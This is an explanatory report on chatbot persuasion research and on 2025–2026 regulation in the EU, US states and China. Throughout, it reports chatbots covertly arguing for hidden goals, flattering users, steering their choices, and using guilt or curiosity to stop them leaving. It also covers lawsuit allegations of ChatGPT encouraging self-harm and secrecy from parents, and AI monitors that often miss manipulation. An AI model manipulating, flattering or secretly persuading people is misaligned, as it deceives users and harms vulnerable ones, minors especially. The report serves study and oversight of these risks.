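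The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which imposes four duties. A July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed part of one of them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | Providers, which develop the system or sell it under their name | 2 August 2026 |
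| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no editor has taken responsibility for | Organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |

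Providers also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "manipulation at scale" among the risks that Article 50 is meant to reduce. The duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot probably does help against impersonation. But it does not require a company to reveal that its chatbot is arguing for something, and a label does little to protect people from being persuaded by a chatbot they already know is a machine. EU rules on political advertising require sponsors to identify themselves. Rauchfleisch and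 Jungherr point out that those rules don't govern chatbots, and suggest the rules as a model.

### Saying what it wants

In the group that saw the chatbot's instructions, support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. These participants argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. They stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than people who had seen no label. They learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim all at once, so it is unclear which of these put them on guard.

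A warning can work without naming a specific motive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a lesson a few sentences long. It explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may have motives beyond informing people, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

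In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, people who had read the warning moved 48 percent less than people who had not (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60 percent).

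Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this added almost nothing to the warning's effect. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, and both results were close to the threshold of statistical significance.

"Half" can make the benefit sound larger than it was, because the average reduction was only about 2 points out of 100. But the warning may have blocked more than half of the real persuasion. The chatbot mostly pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and some answers would have drifted there anyway, which a warning can't prevent.

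The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole. That trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100 relative to the control group. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people who saw the warning could still learn from a chatbot that was right.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings on a chatbot that was trying to correct mistakes. They recruited 2,144 Americans, each of whom held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then spent three rounds arguing for the economists' view, with instructions not to make up evidence. Beforehand, participants saw one of the following:

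- **No warning.**
- **A general notice.** AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and are tools, not final authorities.
- **A partisan warning.** ChatGPT's training data leans towards the party the participant opposes.
- **A stronger partisan warning.** The same text, with true information linking Sam Altman to the opposing party and a real photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

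On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the partisan warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28 percent

It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 percent. In the transcripts, these people wrote and argued more, which suggests they were still paying attention. The general notice made no detectable difference.

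This notice failed but Orchinik and Rand's equally general warning worked, probably because their warning raised the possibility that someone had told the chatbot to persuade. The notice described an accidental flaw that the designers were trying to fix. Readers who suspect a motive have a reason to look for what a source has left out, whereas knowing that it makes mistakes doesn't help them decide which claims to doubt. A bare AI label mentions neither a flaw nor a motive.

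The two experiments also covered different subjects, so this explanation is not proven. Warnings may matter less when the evidence is strong. In Costello and colleagues' study, telling people that a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made no clear difference, and Orchinik and Rand caution that their own result may not extend to factual beliefs. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted sound corrections once they suspected a partisan motive. Politicians who call a chatbot biased could therefore make their supporters resist accurate information as well as propaganda.

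All these results may also overstate how well warnings work, because someone who has just read that a chatbot may be manipulative might not want to admit that it changed their mind.

### A warning at the moment of choice

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) studied choices as well as ratings in *AI Watchdog*. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. For example, it warmly praised one hotel but gave only one flat sentence to a cheaper, better-reviewed hotel nearby. A second AI model monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when this model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to think again.

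| Group | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. But each group had only 30 people, and the differences between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance. The study is evidence that a timely warning can work, but it doesn't show that a warning works better than a briefing.

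People could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the planned attempts. The successful warning did not increase flagging or make people more aware of manipulation afterwards. People who got it seem to have resisted the advice without deciding that anyone was manipulating them. The measure covered only choices where the chatbot was steering them, so we can't tell whether the warning also made them more likely to reject good advice. That is a concern because roughly a third of the dog's barks in this group came when the researchers had planned no manipulation.

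More detailed warnings had a larger effect in Smith, Eslami and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). The researchers had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky decisions with money. After the chatbot's third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked its manipulative replies, and they could click to see the tactic and the hidden motive. The beliefs of people who got the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for the other half.

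The tags were unusually accurate because the software took them from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which no real manipulator would supply. When Smith and colleagues used an AI classifier to detect the tactics from the text alone, its labels matched those of human raters barely more often than chance. The two human raters agreed only moderately with each other. The watchdog's classifier did much better, but it was used to detect blatant cases, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread in Paris. Live warnings may therefore be least reliable for the subtle manipulation that users most need help noticing.

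### Reminders during long use

Several US states require reminders as well as a first disclosure. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, reports that New York requires companion chatbots to show users a message at least every three hours explaining that the companion is not a person and can't feel human emotion. California's rule focuses on minors. Washington requires reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

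These rules assume that repeated reminders that a chatbot is an AI will make people less dependent on it. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether reminders reduce attachment or the time people spend with chatbots. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since participants in the month-long trials knew they were talking to an AI and many still grew attached.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminders could do harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to share more intimate details, which tends to strengthen attachment. It could also sadden isolated people by reminding them that their only companion is artificial. Campos-Castillo told Higley that some vulnerable users might think of suicide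 as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality.

This is an argument for caution rather than a finding, and the evidence for the most serious risk is especially thin. It includes the cases of two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and had written a phrase used by an online community interested in moving to other realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that earlier distress may explain both the interest in other realities and the chatbot use. According to UW-Milwaukee, Laestadius accepts that reminders may help in some settings but doubts that they will do much for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot.

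The statement about emotion in New York's reminder could correct a misunderstanding, since warmer chatbots made people more inclined to think that AI is conscious in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Any message might also help by interrupting a long session. A trial could separate these effects by randomly giving existing users a reminder, a neutral pause or nothing, and then measuring their use, attachment and distress. The interval also matters, because if the clock restarts with each session, someone who talks to a companion for an hour every night would never see a reminder that appears after three hours.

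### Checking the answers instead

Disclosing a chatbot's motive only works if the operator is honest. A campaign that admits its aim may lose half its influence, while one that breaks a disclosure rule loses nothing unless it is caught. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A school or election authority could give a general warning without the operator's help, but people still wouldn't know which chatbot to distrust.

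Auditors can test a chatbot from outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, but they may miss behaviour that depends on the user's views. Access to real conversations would help them catch it. In *Selling in the Wild*, auditors read a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each of two AI sales agents without knowing which agent was which. They also read every conversation that a customer had complained about or software had flagged.

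How much a sample of 2,000 would reveal depends on how common the problem is. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of its conversations, while about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The expected numbers in the sample are:

- covert mentions: 2,000 × 0.034 = 68
- severe distortion: 2,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 1.5

Random sampling could therefore detect a widespread campaign, but it would be a poor way to study rare harms. Complaints and automatic flags are more useful for those. Auditors might see nothing wrong even with the 68 mentions, because each was short and fitted the conversation. Reading the hidden instruction would have revealed the campaign at once, which is a good reason to let auditors see instructions as well as answers.

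Checking a chatbot's instructions is not enough either. OpenAI's sycophantic update came from changes in training, which a system prompt would not have revealed. A company could also show auditors a different prompt from the one it uses. EU law now allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to demand information and carry out inspections when one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as Cuatrecasas explains. Inspectors could use these powers to compare the instructions a company discloses with the ones it uses. But Article 50 contains no duty on persuasive aims for them to enforce, so a chatbot could comply with it by identifying itself as an AI, while still arguing for whatever its company wants.

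## Rules against design that maximises engagement

A company can tell users exactly what its chatbot is and still design it to keep them talking. In 2026 several US states and China began to restrict the techniques companies use to do this. The US rules mainly protect minors. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers everyone, but it applies only where the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

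### New York's twelve barred features

The broadest of the American laws comes from New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a company may not give a minor a chatbot with features that do any of the following:

1. Suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions.
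2. State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. Express personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them.
4. Engage in flattery or sycophancy.
5. Raise the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to a prompt.
6. Use health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.
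7. Deceive minors about the fact that it is a machine and cannot feel.
8. Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations.
9. Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encourage secrecy, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults.
11. Put keeping the user engaged ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.
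12. Produce sexually explicit material.

Item 11 restricts optimising for engagement only when engagement overrides a guardrail. A company could still train a reward model to predict whether a teenager will keep talking, as Chai did with its users, if the resulting replies did not violate the other items. The law also allows persuasion with facts, the most effective known method, so a chatbot may still give a 16-year-old a one-sided list of facts about a policy. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, facts worked far better than emotional appeals.

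The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so it appears to cover general assistants. A chatbot for customer service, research or technical help is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. This breadth makes sense because most people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who had used AI for companionship or support had used a general assistant.

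Adults are affected too, because a company may offer the barred features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it does not know to be minors. Ticking a box marked "over 18" is not enough. A company that prefers not to check ages can remove the features for everyone in the state.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Courts can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for ten flattering replies to one child might be $25,000 or $250,000.

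Nor does it excuse a company that took reasonable precautions, which matters because chatbots' replies vary from one conversation to the next. In the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, the wellness app Flourish put no emotional pressure on users in 200 goodbyes. An app that did so in 1.5 percent of conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing that test:

0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

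A 1.5 percent failure rate would mean 15,000 failures in a million conversations. A careful company could therefore pass a reasonable test and still break the law often.

### Washington, Oregon and California

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was the first comprehensive one. It relies mainly on disclosure, reminders and a protocol for users who mention suicide. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that it does not ban manipulative ways of keeping users engaged.

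Washington and Oregon added such bans for minors in March 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, lists eight techniques that companies in Washington must take reasonable measures to prevent:

- prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave
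- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding or affirming minors in order to reinforce their behaviour or maximise their time with the chatbot. This includes giving rewards on an unpredictable schedule. Companies must also prevent the chatbot from responding to a goodbye by simulating distress or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy.

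These bans on manipulative goodbyes would cover much of what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but Oregon's probably doesn't cover the tactic that worked best. That tactic makes people curious ("Before you go, I want to say one more thing") without expressing distress or asking for sympathy. Washington's ban could cover it as discouraging a break, but none of New York's twelve items clearly does.

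Oregon's definition of a companion is also narrow. The system must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover its chatbot because it never asks emotional questions unprompted. Gluck notes that the definitions in Washington and SB 243 depend more on what a chatbot can do, so they may cover tutors and general assistants.

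California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family has sued OpenAI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) combines three kinds of rule:

- **Limits on replies.** Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards minors. These include claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks and giving praise "disproportionate to the context".
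- **Limits on use.** By default, a minor can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot sends no push notifications and does not carry earlier conversations into new ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.
- **Checks on the company.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor then examines whether it has followed the law.

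The law also bars companies from using personal information from a child's chat to target advertising, but allows them to show labelled adverts related to products the child has expressed interest in during that session. This weakens the incentive to draw out personal details, but companies can still show more adverts in a longer conversation.

| Law | In force | Whom the engagement rules protect | Who can sue |
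|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | No one, since it has no such rules | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | The state and injured users, under consumer protection law |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
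| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Minors and users of unchecked age | The attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | July 2027 for most duties | Minors, and everyone if the company doesn't determine age | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

SB 1119 sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents can sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

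A risk assessment can uncover problems that nobody thought to ban. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025 without a specific test for sycophancy, and a duty to look for risks beforehand might have led it to write one. But SB 1119 counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, so a company could decide that ordinary flattery doesn't qualify.

The first audits are not due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from them until 2032. This exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including some of those that used manipulative goodbyes most often, though their other duties still apply.

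SB 1119 may also leave children in California with fewer protections for six months, unless another provision fills the gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, such as break reminders, without delaying the start date of that change. Under California's usual timetable, the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties only begin on 1 July 2027.

### Rules that also protect adults

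China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They govern services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or foster dependence. It also required companion services to provide an easy way to leave and not to obstruct users who wanted to go.

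These draft rules applied to adults as well as children, and they covered the company's purpose as much as the chatbot's words. Purpose is hard to prove when a company has only trained a chatbot to maximise return visits, because the chatbot may replace users' friends without anyone having intended it. The rule on leaving is easier to enforce, because an inspector can say goodbye to the chatbot and check how it responds.

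Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets a higher bar. It bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
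4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because an effect can be enough in the second step, a company does not have to intend the harm.

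The last step excludes much of the manipulation that researchers have measured. When Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so, it roughly doubled the share of people who chose one. That plausibly meets the first three conditions, but an unwanted e-book is not significant harm. Or take the goodbye that appealed to curiosity, which kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds. If it worked equally well every day for a year, the total would be:

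82 × 365 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3 hours

Losing eight hours a year probably doesn't count as significant harm either, even though the total across millions of users would be very large. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can build up over time, which would help someone who could show that a companion had gradually damaged their health. Proving a breach would still be difficult, because Article 5 requires a link between the technique, a decision and the harm.

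The EU addresses larger-scale manipulation separately, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025). Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. This description fits a covert political campaign, like the one Velez and colleagues simulated, much better than a lonely user's attachment to a companion chatbot. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the AI Act still requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

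### The states' suits against OpenAI

States can also sue without a law specific to chatbots. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The complaints cover more than engagement. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that the chatbot pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

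No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Raine's family alleges in its own suit that ChatGPT brought up suicide twelve times as often as he did. That ratio alone doesn't show that ChatGPT encouraged him, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The transcripts would show which kind of messages ChatGPT sent.

The suits follow years of litigation over social media. From 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over features that they said it had designed to keep young people on Facebook and Instagram, and a settlement with Meta came before the suits against OpenAI. Because a settlement involves no final ruling on the law, it gives courts little guidance on chatbots. Unlike the new state laws, consumer protection suits can cover adults. To win, however, a state usually has to show that a company acted unfairly or deceptively, and making a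 chatbot very pleasant to talk to is not in itself unfair or deceptive.

### What companies require of themselves

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. When the company released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it reported that the model had not reached this threshold.

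Akbulut and colleagues later experimented with the same model and found that more manipulative tactics did not mean more influence on policy views. The company therefore needs experiments with people, as well as counts of tactics, to test for the threshold. The threshold concerns deliberate misuse, so it would also hardly apply to a chatbot that made millions of users slightly too attached to it.

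OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories in its original Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasive text. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

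There is a case for this, since the field evidence gives little reason to group political persuasion with biological weapons, and the usage rules apply to all of OpenAI's models, however capable. But those rules bind customers and don't limit how persuasive OpenAI makes its own models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a later version of GPT-4o was markedly more persuasive than an earlier one, probably because of post-training. If OpenAI had kept persuasion as a tracked category, it would have had a reason to measure that change before release.

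In October 2025, after publishing estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The company decides what counts as passing and can change the test. That is the main weakness of all these voluntary rules, and a reason for outside audits like those California will require.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict speech, and courts have not settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, a federal judge in the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother declined to rule at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. Gluck warns that Oregon's limits on what a companion may express to minors could raise First Amendment concerns. New York's limits are broader because they include opinions.

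States can reply that they have long banned deceptive selling. A chatbot that tells a child it is alive makes a false statement on behalf of a company that profits if the child believes it. This strongly supports banning claims to be human or conscious, but it doesn't justify banning opinions or praise, which the company may consider sincere advice. Rules on push notifications and session length may be easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot writes, although a court could see a time limit as a restriction on access to speech.

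The quality of the evidence could matter in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed correlation, not causation. Research on teenagers and chatbots is also correlational, and the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano included only adults. States have better evidence for banning manipulative goodbyes, because De Freitas and colleagues tested them in a randomised experiment, though also with adults.

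The federal government may intervene before the courts do. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. New York, California and Washington have each included a clause meant to preserve the rest of their law if a court strikes down one part.

### What counts as flattery

If a 15-year-old shares an essay and a chatbot replies, "Your opening paragraph is excellent," New York law allows the reply as fair feedback but prohibits it as flattery, a word the law does not define. Gluck told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (February 2026) makes a similar complaint about Washington's bill and calls for objective, testable requirements.

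The other states narrow the term. Washington's version requires praise to be excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and California's requires it to be out of proportion to the context. Both still depend on judgement. Washington's also requires showing that the praise was designed for those purposes, which is hard if it came from training on users' ratings.

Regulators could make the rule testable by having a chatbot mark the same essays twice, once presented as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the marks were consistently higher when the essays were presented as the user's own, the difference would measure flattery, and a regulator could set a limit on it. New York's attorney general can write regulations and could adopt such a test. Without one, companies may train their chatbots to avoid praising children at all, which would be a loss for a child who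 had written something good.

### Age checks and lost benefits

A company that treats children differently has to find out which users are children, so it must check adults too. Many people confide in a chatbot because it feels anonymous, and being asked for identification could put them off. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring companies to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. California mainly relies on an age range supplied by the user's operating system or app store, so the chatbot company may never need to see an identity document.

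An adult who refuses an age check may get the version of a chatbot meant for children. In New York, that version would offer no opinions and couldn't recall that the user was ill the day before. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, but that law concerned material that states can legally keep from minors. Most of what people discuss with chatbots doesn't fall into that category.

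Strict rules may also deprive young people of useful tools. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year. Almost any chatbot is capable of a bad reply, so he feared that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

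SB 1119 avoids this by requiring reasonable measures instead of perfect safety. OpenAI supported it, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A company's support for a rule may mean the rule is workable, or that it has little effect on the company.

The trials suggest that most users would lose little if chatbots were less affectionate. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots did not improve adults' mental health compared with colder ones, and people rated the two kinds about equally helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm also made more factual mistakes. A chatbot can help a teenager rehearse a difficult conversation without claiming to love them.

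New York's limit on memory is harder to defend. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide, the law appears to stop it from using that information on Tuesday, even to respond more carefully. California's default against memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe. Memory also made little difference to users in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so New York may be giving up a safety feature for very little protection. The attorney general could try to clarify the point in regulations, but an amendment would be safer.

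### Whether adults need the same limits

The trial evidence does not support a general ban on warm chatbots for adults. Warmth made people more attached but did them no measurable harm on average. Adults may reasonably choose a friendlier chatbot, just as they choose other pleasures that do them no measurable good. The trials can't rule out serious harm to a few people, but crisis protocols or limits that users set for themselves would be better ways to protect them, because they would interfere less with everyone else than a ban on warmth.

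The case for extending the rules on goodbyes is better. Someone who says they are leaving has already made a choice, and a chatbot that pretends to be hurt gives them no useful reason to change it. Lawmakers don't need to prove that such replies cause loneliness or depression, just as they don't need to prove that a subscription harms people's health before requiring companies to make it easy to cancel. An exception could allow role-play in which the user has asked for a clingy character.

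Daily time limits are much harder to justify for adults. The link between long chats and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial is only a correlation, and no trial has tested a limit. California's two-hour default for minors has the same problem, though parents can change it. Researchers could help measure the effect of a limit by comparing teenagers in California with teenagers in states without one, before and after July 2027, as long as companies don't introduce the same limit everywhere at once.
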